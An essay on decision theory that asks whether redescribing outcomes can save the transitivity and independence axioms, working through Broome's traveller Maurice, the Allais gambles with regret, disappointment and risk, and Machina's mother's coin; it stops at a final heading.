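Maurice prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer home to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to home. No utility function can represent these preferences, since it would have to satisfy u(H) > u(R) > u(M) > u(H).

Maurice has a reason for each of his choices. In Filipović's (2024) retelling, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, visiting cities bores Maurice, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome than climb. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't bother him, because he regards it as cultured. These reasons make a fair amount of sense, and similar cases are easy to invent, since the agent only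 needs to care about something, such as cowardice, that matters in some of the pairs and not in others.

### Home as two outcomes

The usual defence of transitivity is that Maurice's choices involve four outcomes instead of three. Staying at home after turning down Rome (Hᵣ) differs from staying at home after turning down the mountains (Hₘ), because only Hₘ is cowardly.

| Options | What he chooses | Preference, redescribed |
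|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | home | Hᵣ > R |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | R > M |
| Mountaineering or home | mountaineering | M > Hₘ |

His preferences now form an ordinary ranking, Hᵣ > R > M > Hₘ, which utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would represent.

Unfortunately, the procedure works whatever the agent's reasons are. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can replace A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The circle then becomes a ranking, with the first of these at the top and the second at the bottom.

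Filipović applies this to Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, but likes it when he could have Renault. These feelings have nothing to do with returns, so Herb seems plainly irrational. Yet if we count "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" as separate outcomes, his preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

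Decision theorists saw this danger long before Broome wrote about Maurice. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote several of them in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* Howard Raiffa (1968) and Amos Tversky (1975) were discussing the Allais gambles, where a theorist can save the axioms by adding regret to one of the outcomes. Raiffa complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky wrote that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, we can always make them satisfy the axioms, and the theory becomes empty "from both descriptive and normative standpoints". It could then neither predict people's choices nor criticise them. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson (1979) similarly argued that P4, Savage's axiom on the size of prizes, would be a tautology if theorists redefined the outcomes every time someone seemed to violate it. They wanted a balance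 between redefining outcomes and letting violations stand.

### Broome's argument against moderate Humeans

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, uses this problem to argue that the moderate Humean view of rationality is unstable. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In Broome's terms, an extreme Humean thinks that no preference is irrational and adds no further requirement. A moderate Humean agrees that no preference is irrational on its own, but thinks that some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Anyone who takes the axioms to be the whole of practical rationality is a moderate Humean.

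To see why, suppose we split all three of Maurice's options. Whatever he chooses, he will have turned down something else, so there are six outcomes. Rₕ, for instance, is going to Rome having turned down home. His preferences are then

Hᵣ > Rₕ,  Rₘ > Mᵣ,  Mₕ > Hₘ.

No outcome appears twice in his three preferences. Transitivity only applies to a pair of preferences that share an outcome, so it does not restrict these three, and it still would not if he reversed any of them.

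To get the restriction back, we need some of these outcomes to be equally desirable. Suppose that rationality required Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and likewise for Rome and for mountaineering. With ~ for indifference, we would have

Hᵣ > Rₕ ~ Rₘ > Mᵣ ~ Mₕ > Hₘ ~ Hᵣ,

which is a circle again. All three indifferences are necessary, and a preference within any one of the pairs could break the circle. Broome concludes that transitivity has content only if there are rational requirements of indifference, which forbid an agent to prefer one outcome to another when the difference between them doesn't justify it.

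Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs a dilemma for the moderate Humean. If she accepts a requirement of indifference, she holds that a certain preference is irrational whatever else the agent prefers, so she is no longer a Humean. If she accepts no such requirement, she must allow any circular choices, which makes her an extreme Humean.

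#### Preferences that no choice could show

She could object that transitivity still has some content. If we split only home, Maurice prefers Hᵣ to R and R to M, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home having turned down Rome (Hᵣ) to going mountaineering (M). If he doesn't, he is irrational, and we can say so without any requirement of indifference.

But Maurice could never show this preference in a choice. If mountaineering were an option and he stayed at home, he would have turned down the mountains, so he would get Hₘ instead of Hᵣ. He also could not choose between Hᵣ and Hₘ, since each is available only when the other is not. The six outcomes make fifteen pairs, but he could face only three of those pairs in a choice between two holidays. Broome calls a preference practical if it can matter to a choice. Transitivity may constrain Maurice's other preferences, but Broome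 argues that a moderate Humean has to allow any pattern of practical ones.

Maurice could try to show his preference indirectly, for instance by paying a travel agent not to mention the mountains. But paying to avoid the offer may be another cowardly way of turning it down.

The problem is worst for those who define preference by choice, as Broome does for convenience in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), because nobody could give Maurice a choice between Hᵣ and M. If preferences are judgements, he can surely think it better to stay at home without having refused the mountains, just as Mr Smith could prefer his wife's survival. A Humean who takes this view can say that transitivity constrains real attitudes, but she still needs a way to find out what those attitudes are.

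### Three principles of individuation

A principle of individuation says when two outcomes may count as different. Lara Buchak discusses three of them in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), and Baccelli and Mongin criticise each in turn. The principles count outcomes as different in exactly these cases:

- By justifiers: some difference between the outcomes makes it rational to prefer one of them.
- By actual preferences: the agent in fact prefers one of them.
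- By properties: one of them has a property that the agent wants, or wants to avoid, and the other lacks it.

#### Justifiers

Broome himself proposes individuating outcomes by justifiers. He regards this as essentially the same condition as a requirement of indifference, because if rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, nothing about them can justify a preference. For Broome, whether a fact is a justifier depends on whether it affects how good the outcome is. According to Filipović, Broome grants that Maurice has a justifier if refusing the mountains to stay at home really is cowardly. Herb presumably has none, since his Fiat shares will earn the same return whichever shares he turned down.

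José Luis Bermúdez (2009) objected that it is hard to find an independent basis for this principle's notion of rationality. Filipović illustrates the difficulty by changing Maurice's reasons. Suppose Maurice doesn't worry about cowardice, but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down a trip to see them. This feeling is a justifier if it makes staying at home worse. But to decide whether it does, we seem to need to know already whether Maurice can reasonably let the options he rejected affect how he values an evening at home. If any unpleasant feeling made an option worse, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen would count as a justifier too.

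Baccelli and Mongin think that "rational" is ambiguous here between formal and substantive rationality. Formal rationality requires only that Maurice's choices fit together once we suppose that he minds being a coward. They do, but anybody's choices would fit together under a suitable supposition. Substantive rationality depends on whether cowardice is worth worrying about when planning a holiday, and perhaps on what justifies our disapproval of cowards in general. Decision theory is mostly about formal rationality, so Baccelli and Mongin would reword the principle to count two outcomes as different if we could postulate a preference between them that would make the agent's choice rational.

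This version is open to an objection by James Dreier (1996). A dislike of cowardice could explain Maurice's choices, but it doesn't follow that he has one. Perhaps he has never thought about cowardice and hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular. In that case he does violate transitivity, even though someone else could make the same choices for good reasons.

Richard Bradley is broadly sympathetic to redescription but rejects individuation by justifiers. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), he argues that norms can determine the relevant preferences even if those preferences are not a matter of rationality. Maurice might come from a family of climbers whose code of honour makes it shameful to refuse a climb. That shame seems enough to distinguish the two ways of staying at home, whether or not rationality has any bearing on honour.

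#### Actual preferences

Dreier thinks that Broome's principle constrains people too much, and that Maurice may have his preferences as long as he has reasons for them. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about what he would be turning down. If Maurice says yes, he has two different outcomes in mind. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational. On this view, Herb is rational if he minds which shares he turned down, and irrational if he cares only about his return.

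Dreier also has a test for whether Maurice's reasons are of the right kind, which is whether he prefers Hᵣ to M. This is the preference that transitivity demands of him and that no choice could show. Mamou argues that an agent can fail this test and still be rational. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but her reasons are different. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she is sensitive to an old rivalry between Italy and her own country, and would feel homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. So it is Rome that we should split, and her ranking is

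Rₘ > M > H > Rₕ.

Mauricette prefers M to H even when the alternative to staying at home was Rome, so she fails the test. Her preferences seem no less reasonable than Maurice's.

An obvious amendment is to test whichever option the agent would split. We would then ask Mauricette whether she prefers Rₘ to H, and she does. Mamou replies that agents would have to work through many impossible comparisons before they could claim to be rational. That would be tedious, but it doesn't show that the amended test gives wrong answers.

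Mamou also argues that an agent can pass the test for the wrong reasons. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she prefers Hᵣ to M because she is relieved not to be homesick in Rome. Mamou holds that this preference does not justify her circle, since her feelings about Rome explain the circle. This example is less convincing. If Alanis feels this relief, then staying at home is two different outcomes for her as well, and Hᵣ > R > M > Hₘ is a consistent ranking.

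Baccelli and Mongin consider individuation by actual preferences the best of the three principles, but they doubt that it offers much guidance in practice. To apply it to Maurice, a theorist has to establish both that Maurice distinguishes between the two ways of staying at home and that he prefers one to the other. He might see that refusing the mountains looks cowardly and not care. Asking him may settle both questions in a case this simple, but it is less likely to work when the theorist's description is so artificial that the agent might not understand it. Baccelli and Mongin would then let the theorist assume, out of charity, that the agent has whatever preference would make sense of her choices. Broome's principle, read formally, then serves as a rule of thumb when better evidence is lacking.

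#### Properties

Buchak finds the idea of individuating outcomes by their properties in Philip Pettit (1991), who held that people are moved to choose an option by its properties. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who was hoping to spend the evening with him. One property of the outing attracts him and another puts him off. In Maurice's case the relevant property is cowardice, which Hₘ has and Hᵣ lacks. Pettit concluded that decision theory depends on our everyday understanding of people's motives, because the theory takes outcomes as given and we need that understanding to determine which outcomes are the same.

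Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate principle. The properties Maurice cares about are the reasons for his preferences, and a theorist who wants to know his preferences should try to guess those reasons anyway. The two principles differ only when properties cancel out. Suppose that turning down Rome would spare Maurice the shame but cause an equally unpleasant quarrel with his wife. The two ways of staying at home would have different properties, but he would be indifferent between them. They would therefore have the same utility, and his expected utilities would be the same whether we counted them as one outcome or two.

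### Letting the agent draw the distinctions

If the agent's own distinctions determine which outcomes are different, a Humean has an answer to Broome. The circle in Maurice's preferences returns if he is indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, between the two ways of visiting Rome, and between the two ways of mountaineering, whether or not rationality requires him to be. His choices are then irrational, and the Humean can say so without condemning any single preference. Transitivity therefore constrains the preferences of anyone who doesn't care what she turned down, which is probably most people in most choices.

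Mamou defends a reply of this kind, arguing that whoever describes a decision problem assumes the description includes everything the agent cares about. For example, when a textbook discusses bets on the colour of a ball, we assume that the bettor doesn't also enjoy looking at red balls. Maurice therefore can't maintain both that "home" covers everything he cares about and that he cares which option he turned down. He is irrational if the three-outcome description is complete, but not if the four-outcome one is. We can use decision theory to assess him under either description, but not to determine which is correct. Mamou leaves that question to a separate theory of representation, which doesn't yet exist, and admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed there.

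The choice of description also matters in an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most subjects preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. When the same choice was described in terms of deaths, most preferred a 1/3 chance that nobody would die to a programme under which 400 would certainly die. Theorists usually call these preferences inconsistent. As Mamou points out, this assumes that "being saved" and "not dying" are the same outcome to the subjects. A Humean can't insist that they are, so she has to ask the subjects. If they agree that they care only about how many people live, she can call their preferences inconsistent.

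#### Maurice in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Mamou considers whether a different decision theory would avoid the problem. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, probability and desirability both attach to propositions, and there are no separate states, acts and outcomes. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, then

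Des(H) = P(C | H) · Des(H and C) + P(not C | H) · Des(H and not C).

Let staying at home have a desirability of 0 if he looks like a coward and 3 if he doesn't, as in the ranking above. If he thinks each equally likely, Des(H) is 1.5, between 2 for Rome and 1 for mountaineering. H has the same desirability however finely we divide it, so it seems he should rank Rome first, home second and mountaineering third, without any circle.

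But Maurice can say that he is evaluating something more specific than H. When the alternative is mountaineering, he knows that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home, so he is evaluating "H and C", which has a desirability of 0. When the alternative is Rome, he is evaluating "H and not C", which has a desirability of 3. The theory doesn't determine which proposition describes his option, so the question of how to describe it remains.

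### Whether unlimited redescription is a defect

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all substantive limits on redescription and regards the dispute about them as largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they define utility over material goods and hope it predicts what consumers will buy. Philosophers mostly want a general theory of how to pursue one's goals in light of one's information, and they use "utility" to cover everything the agent ultimately cares about, including politeness, fairness and safety. In the philosophers' sense of utility, expected utility theory is compatible with any behaviour. Schwarz thinks it should be, since for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way.

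Schwarz also argues against individuation by justifiers. Suppose that rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone irrationally prefers x, chooses it whenever she can, and would pay to get it. On Broome's principle, x and y are the same outcome and have the same utility, so she fails to maximise expected utility when she pays for x. Schwarz thinks this misdescribes her, because she is doing what she should do given what she wants, and it is her desire that is irrational.

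This seems right, but it doesn't apply to Broome's other formulation, the requirement of indifference. Under that requirement, x and y can be different outcomes with different utilities, and the fault lies in the preference itself. Broome treats the two formulations as equivalent, and they may well count the same people as irrational, but only the requirement of indifference places the fault where Schwarz thinks it belongs. However, it assumes that a preference can be irrational for its content alone, which a Humean denies.

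Baccelli and Mongin complain that redescriptions are ad hoc. Schwarz replies that they seem so only if we start by assuming that outcomes are material goods. We could instead take an outcome to be a complete possible world, which includes everything that would be true if the agent chose the act. The fact that Maurice turned down the mountains would then be part of the outcome from the start.

Another of their objections is harder to answer. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, distinguish what they call logical triviality from the worry that theorists can put anything they like into an outcome. A redescription is logically trivial if it saves an axiom only by making it inapplicable. They would like the axiom, together with the new description, to imply the choices that seemed to refute it. In Maurice's case it doesn't, because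 Hᵣ > R and R > M don't imply anything about whether he prefers M to Hₘ. We can predict that he will go climbing only if we know how much he minds being a coward, for example that it lowers the utility of staying at home from 3 to 0. We could then also predict that he would accept any other frightening holiday with a utility above 0, if refusing it would shame him just as much. These predictions could be false, but they depend on an assumption about his psychology that the axioms don't supply.

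Filipović would give up fine-grained redescription and accept that transitivity is not a universal requirement. Maurice would then violate it without being irrational, because it wouldn't apply to decisions like his. The axiom would keep its strength wherever it does apply. But this approach needs a rule for which decisions are exempt, and a rule that exempts Maurice but not Herb may be at least as hard to find as a principle of individuation that separates them.

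Outcomes can be redescribed without limit, and how much this matters depends on what utility is. A realist thinks Herb has desires that don't depend on how he chooses. He wants only a high return, so it is false to describe him as also caring about which shares he turned down, and his preferences violate transitivity. A constructivist has only Herb's choices to go on. She has to fix the outcomes in advance, as economists do when they define utility over material goods, because otherwise the axioms would allow any choice he could make.

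## The Allais gambles and outcomes that include regret or risk

The traveller's choices involved no uncertainty. Theorists also redescribe outcomes to defend the axioms about uncertain prospects, usually in response to a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|
| A: 100 for certain | C: 100 with probability 0.11, nothing with probability 0.89 |
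| B: 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 | D: 500 with probability 0.10, nothing with probability 0.90 |

Allais would choose A over B and D over C, and in experiments with similar gambles many people do the same. Baccelli and Mongin report two reasons he gave. The first is that A guarantees a fortune, which a prudent person may refuse to give up for any gamble that could leave her with nothing, however unlikely that is. Neither C nor D guarantees a prize, and they are almost equally likely to pay nothing, so she may as well try for the larger prize. The second is that the weight of one chance depends on the other chances in the gamble. The chance of nothing is one percentage point higher in B than in A, and in D than in C. Allais thought this extra point mattered less in D, where it raises the chance of nothing from 89 to 90 per cent, than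 in B, where it is the only chance of nothing.

No utility function for money fits both choices. If she prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

If she prefers D to C, then

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

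The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are.

She breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Let L be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. A and B both give her an 89 per cent chance of 100, and in the remaining 11 per cent of cases she gets 100 under A and L under B. C and D both give her an 89 per cent chance of nothing, and in the remaining 11 per cent she gets 100 under C and L under D. Independence therefore requires her to choose A and C if she prefers 100 to L, and B and D if she prefers L.

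Many decision theorists concluded only that expected utility theory describes people badly. Savage thought the choices were a mistake that people should correct. Allais meant them as an argument about rationality, and Mongin and Baccelli say this argument has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, neither choosing A and D nor obeying the axioms is irrational. On the stronger reading, A and D are the only rational choices for at least some people.

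### Nothing, with regret

Philosophers usually discuss a version in which somebody draws one of a hundred numbered balls from an urn:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

A and B pay the same as each other on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other balls, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under the sure-thing principle, she should ignore balls 12 to 100, so she should choose either A and C or B and D.

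This version implicitly replaces von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, where lotteries have no states, with something closer to Savage's. Baccelli and Mongin point out that independence is stronger than the sure-thing principle, so defending the principle would not be enough to defend independence. They discuss this version anyway because philosophers have long used it.

The proposed rescue appeals to regret. If she chooses B and draws ball 11, she gets nothing and knows that A would have made her rich. If she chooses D and gets nothing, she can tell herself that she would probably have got nothing from C either. So the theorist relabels one outcome:

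| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 500 | 0, with regret | 100 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

B and D now differ on ball 11. The sure-thing principle links the two choices only if B and D give the same outcomes on balls 1 to 11, so she can choose A and D without violating it.

She could also choose B and C, or any other pair. To derive Allais's choices from the theory, we need to know how bad the regret is. Suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million has 1, and 500 million has 1.5. Then C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.15, so she chooses D. Without regret, B would be worth 0.15 + 0.89 = 1.04, which is more than A's 1. If "nothing, with regret" has a utility of −5, B is worth 0.15 + 0.89 − 0.05 = 0.99, so she chooses A.

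The regret must be large because it has only a one per cent chance of occurring. It must lower her utility by more than four times what 100 million francs are worth to her. The required amount depends on how much she values the larger prize. If 500 million has a utility of only 1.2, the regret needs to lower her utility by only a little more than 1.

#### Objections to the label

Baccelli and Mongin object that the rescue is incomplete and, like the traveller's, logically trivial. Someone who chooses A and draws one of balls 1 to 10 has missed 500 million and may regret this too. The same goes for C. If we add these regrets to the table, the result depends on how they compare with the regret on ball 11, which the label alone doesn't specify.

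The story about D is also shaky. If she chooses D and learns only that she has won nothing, there is a 1 in 90 chance that C would have paid. But if she sees that the ball is number 11, she knows C would have paid 100 million, just as A would have in the first choice.

Mongin and Baccelli make a similar point using the lottery L. Suppose B and D each run in two stages, with an 11 per cent chance of reaching L at the first stage. Someone who reaches L and loses has missed 500 million by a 1 in 11 chance, and the other first-stage outcome is no longer possible. It is hard to see why she should be more disappointed if she started with B than if she started with D. But the relabelling requires this difference, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall chances. A defender of the theory can't reject that equivalence,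 because it is part of the theory.

She could insist that the first stage still matters, because choosing B meant giving up a certainty and choosing D did not. This is psychologically possible, but it means that the bad feeling is about the risk she took, not about what she would otherwise have received.

### What full theories of regret and disappointment predict

Baccelli and Mongin's main complaint is that the relabelling makes no use of existing theories of regret. Economists have developed several, which we can use to predict what a regretful person would choose.

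The simplest rule is minimax regret. For each ball, the agent's regret is the difference between the utility of what she gets and the utility of the best prize she could have got on that ball. She judges an option by its largest possible regret and chooses the option for which this is smallest. With the utilities above, the regrets are as follows:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
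| A, when she could have had B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, when she could have had A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, when she could have had D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D, when she could have had C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

She chooses A, as Allais would, but she also chooses C, for the same reason. More refined theories, such as David Bell's (1982), weigh each regret by its probability and also count the utility of the prize. They still compare the options ball by ball, so they treat the two choices alike. They satisfy the sure-thing principle and therefore can't reproduce Allais's choices.

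Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's theory (1982) can reproduce the common Allais choices only by assuming that each option has its own separate draw. Then someone who gets nothing from B has certainly missed 100 million, while someone who gets nothing from D has only an 11 per cent chance of having missed a prize. This matches the original story about regret well, but with this assumption the theory violates the sure-thing principle.

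Disappointment differs from regret because the person compares her prize with what her own option would have paid on other balls, rather than with what another option would have paid on the same ball. In a simplified version of Bell's 1988 theory of disappointment, she subtracts a penalty whenever she wins less than the option's average payout. The table uses a utility equal to the prize in millions and a penalty of 1.09 times the shortfall.

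| | Average payout | Shortfall if she wins 100 | Shortfall if she wins nothing | Expected value after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | cannot happen | 100 |
| B | 139 | 39 | 139 | 99.65 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0.33 |
| D | 50 | cannot happen | 50 | 0.95 |

She chooses A and D. This requires a multiplier between about 1.08 and 1.11, though a penalty that grows more slowly than the shortfall allows a wider range. Baccelli and Mongin instead have her judge each option by its worst result. Contrary to their intention, that rule favours C over D, because the worst result of C is a shortfall of 11 and the worst result of D is a shortfall of 50. But taking the average does yield Allais's choices, so a theory of disappointment can explain them.

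Counting disappointment as part of an outcome means giving up the sure-thing principle, because what happens on ball 11 can no longer be judged separately from the prizes on the other balls. If the prize on balls 12 to 100 falls from 100 to nothing, the average payout of B falls from 139 to 50, so drawing ball 11 becomes less disappointing.

Baccelli and Mongin conclude that once a defender of the principle replaces the label with a real theory, she can keep the principle or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

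### Risk as part of the outcome

The dilemma depends on what counts as an outcome. Bell's theory violates the sure-thing principle if outcomes are sums of money. But if "nothing, when the average payout was 139 million" and "nothing, when the average payout was 50 million" are different outcomes, the last column of the table is an ordinary expected utility and the principle holds, though only vacuously.

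Schwarz would prefer to develop theories this way, keeping the rule of maximising expected utility and restricting the utility function. Mongin and Baccelli think this approach would be "utterly unpractical" for regret and disappointment. They think theorists should include these feelings in the evaluation of outcomes, not in their description. Schwarz allows that they may be right about convenience. Convenience matters for a predictive theory, but it has little bearing on whether Allais's choices are rational.

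As an example of the approach, Schwarz cites Richard Pettigrew's *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015), which restates Buchak's theory of risk in these terms. In Buchak's theory, two people can have the same beliefs and value money the same way but give different weight to the chance of doing better than the worst result. She represents this weight with a risk function r. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst prize. For each better prize, we add the improvement in utility over the prize just below it, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

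A cautious agent with r(p) = p² and the same utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 values B at 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.9851.

| | Expected utility | Buchak's value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.04 | 0.9851 | 0.0549 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 | 0.0979 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.135 |

On Buchak's theory, the agent chooses A and D. We can represent these choices as maximising expected utility if we treat the difference in the last column as a penalty for the gamble's riskiness and subtract it from the utility of each of its prizes. "100 million, won in B" then has a utility of 1 − 0.0549 = 0.9451, while "100 million for certain" still has a utility of 1. The expected utility of each gamble now equals Buchak's value for it.

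This shows that expected utility theory can represent any choice made by someone who follows Buchak's rule, but not that it explains the choice. The penalties came from Buchak's formula, and we could have calculated penalties in the same way for any rule that gives each gamble a number. All the predictions still come from the formula. The real disagreement is about psychology, namely whether the agent combines her desires cautiously or has a further desire to avoid risk.

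Buchak holds that the risk function represents neither a belief nor a desire, but how a person structures the possible realisation of her aims. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), find this hard to accept. They imagine Ann and Bob, who both value each extra dollar equally. Ann would pay up to $5 for an even chance of winning $10, but Bob would pay at most $3. Bob prefers a world where he has $5 to one where he has the gamble, and he will hedge his bets to bring this about. Buchak describes desires as attitudes that we try to make the world fit, so Bob's caution seems to be a desire.

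They agree with Buchak that the standard theory misdescribes such people. It represents dislike of risk as a utility function that rises more slowly as the agent gets more, which conflates disliking risk with valuing additional goods less. In an example by Bengt Hansson, a professional gambler who doesn't mind risk refuses to exchange his copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. He refuses because he has no use for a second or third copy.

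#### Chances that carry value

Stefánsson and Bradley themselves propose that people care about chances as well as outcomes, so the utility function should cover propositions about chances, such as "there is a 1 per cent chance that I get nothing". In the standard theory, reducing the chance of getting nothing by one percentage point is always worth the same. An agent who cares about chances may value a reduction from 1 per cent to zero more than one from 90 per cent to 89. For example, suppose she dislikes any risk of getting nothing, and such a risk lowers a gamble's value to her by 0.05, whatever its size. With the same utilities for money as before, A is worth 1, B is worth 1.04 − 0.05 = 0.99, C is worth 0.06 and D is worth 0.10, so she makes Allais's choices.

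The proposal also covers a case that Buchak's theory doesn't. A bettor knows that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, but she has no idea which. She is equally confident that each will land heads but, like most people in such experiments, would pay more for a $10 bet on the fair one. Buchak's theory gives both bets the same value because each has a 1/2 probability of winning. But the chances differ, since the fair coin certainly gives her a half chance of winning, whereas the other gives her either a certainty or no chance. If a half chance of $10 is worth 6 to her and a certain $10 is worth 10, the bet on the fair coin is worth 6 and the bet on the other is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5.

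An agent with such preferences violates what Stefánsson and Bradley call Chance Neutrality, which is roughly the principle that once you know you have a good, it makes no difference how likely you were to get it. In *How Valuable Are Chances?* (2015), they ask whether winning a lottery is even better news if your chance was one in ten billion. Neutrality is strongly intuitive in such cases. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives the example of someone who finds a lottery ticket. Once she knows it is the winning ticket, it would be irrational for her to prefer that it came from a smaller lottery.

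Chance Neutrality is much less plausible when the good goes to one of several people with an equal claim to it. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, most people think a fair lottery is the better way to decide, because the patient who dies has then at least had a chance. I think whether past chances matter depends on the good, which is a reason to treat Chance Neutrality as a description of some preferences rather than a requirement on all of them.

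### Acts that nobody could perform

An outcome's description can include regret, disappointment and risk, but Savage's theory then requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including the new ones. Broome calls this requirement the rectangular field assumption. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) report in *Counterfactual Desirability* that Broome noticed a tension between this assumption and his own proposal to include regret and fairness in outcomes.

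If "nothing, with regret" is an outcome, there must be a constant act that yields it on all hundred balls. But this is the regret of someone who gave up a certain 100 million for a gamble and lost. An act that pays nothing on every ball is not a gamble, so she can't regret having gambled and lost. If she turned down 100 million for a certain nothing, she would regret having been stupid, which is a different feeling from regretting a reasonable risk.

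The other descriptions are worse because they lead to constant acts that are logically impossible, like the bet that pays Mr Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails. A constant act that yields "nothing, when the average payout was 139 million" would have an average payout of both zero and 139 million. One that yields "100 million, won in B" would have to be gamble B without B's other prizes.

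A theorist can't leave out the impossible acts, because Savage needs constant acts to rank outcomes. The impossible acts also give the sure-thing principle whatever content it still has after the relabelling. Consider an act D*, which is the same as D except that ball 11 yields "nothing, with regret". B and D* agree on balls 1 to 11, as do A and C. So if she prefers A to B, the principle requires her to prefer C to D*. With the utilities from the regret example, she does, since C is worth 0.11 and D* is worth 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. But she could never choose D*, because when the alternative is C she has no certain fortune to give up. So the principle does constrain her, but only in a comparison that no choice could reveal. In the same way, transitivity required the traveller to prefer an evening at home to mountaineering, though he could not have chosen that evening when mountaineering was the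 alternative.

If preferences are judgements, she may still be able to rank outcomes by judging how bad such a feeling would be compared with others. Savage's theorem also requires her to judge acts that would produce the feeling in circumstances where nobody could have it, and it is less clear that she can do that.

#### The mother's coin

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has no states, but a similar problem arises with lotteries. Peter Diamond (1967) raised the underlying difficulty, and Mark Machina (1989) gave it a domestic form. A mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. If D and S stand for the daughter and the son getting the treat, her preferences require

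u(D) < 0.5 u(D) + 0.5 u(S) and u(S) < 0.5 u(D) + 0.5 u(S).

An average can't exceed both of the numbers it averages, so no utility function over who gets the treat fits her preferences. Bradley and Stefánsson note that Buchak's theory can't fit them either, because under it a gamble is never worth more than its best prize.

The mother also violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose the daughter gets the treat if the coin lands heads. The mother would rather give it to the son on tails than give it to the daughter either way. By the principle, what happens on heads shouldn't affect this preference. So if the son gets the treat on heads, she should still prefer to give it to him on tails. But then he gets it either way, and she would rather toss the coin than give it to him outright.

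The obvious solution is to include the fair toss in the outcome. Let "the daughter gets the treat" have a utility of 1 and "the daughter gets the treat by a fair toss" have a utility of 1.2, and likewise for the son. The toss is then worth 1.2, so the mother prefers it to giving the treat to one child directly. This also explains why she won't toss again when the loser complains, because that child has already had a fair chance.

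The theory, however, requires her to have preferences over all lotteries whose prizes are these outcomes. One of them gives a 90 per cent chance of "the daughter gets the treat by a fair toss" and a 10 per cent chance of "the son gets the treat by a fair toss". Its expected utility is 1.2, so she must like it as much as the fair toss. But this lottery is impossible, because a fair toss gives the daughter a 50 per cent chance, not 90. A simpler example is the lottery in which the daughter is certain to win the fair toss. We could try to describe a genuine 90:10 lottery by adding the outcome "the daughter gets the treat by a biased toss", but this would create more impossible lotteries.

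### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

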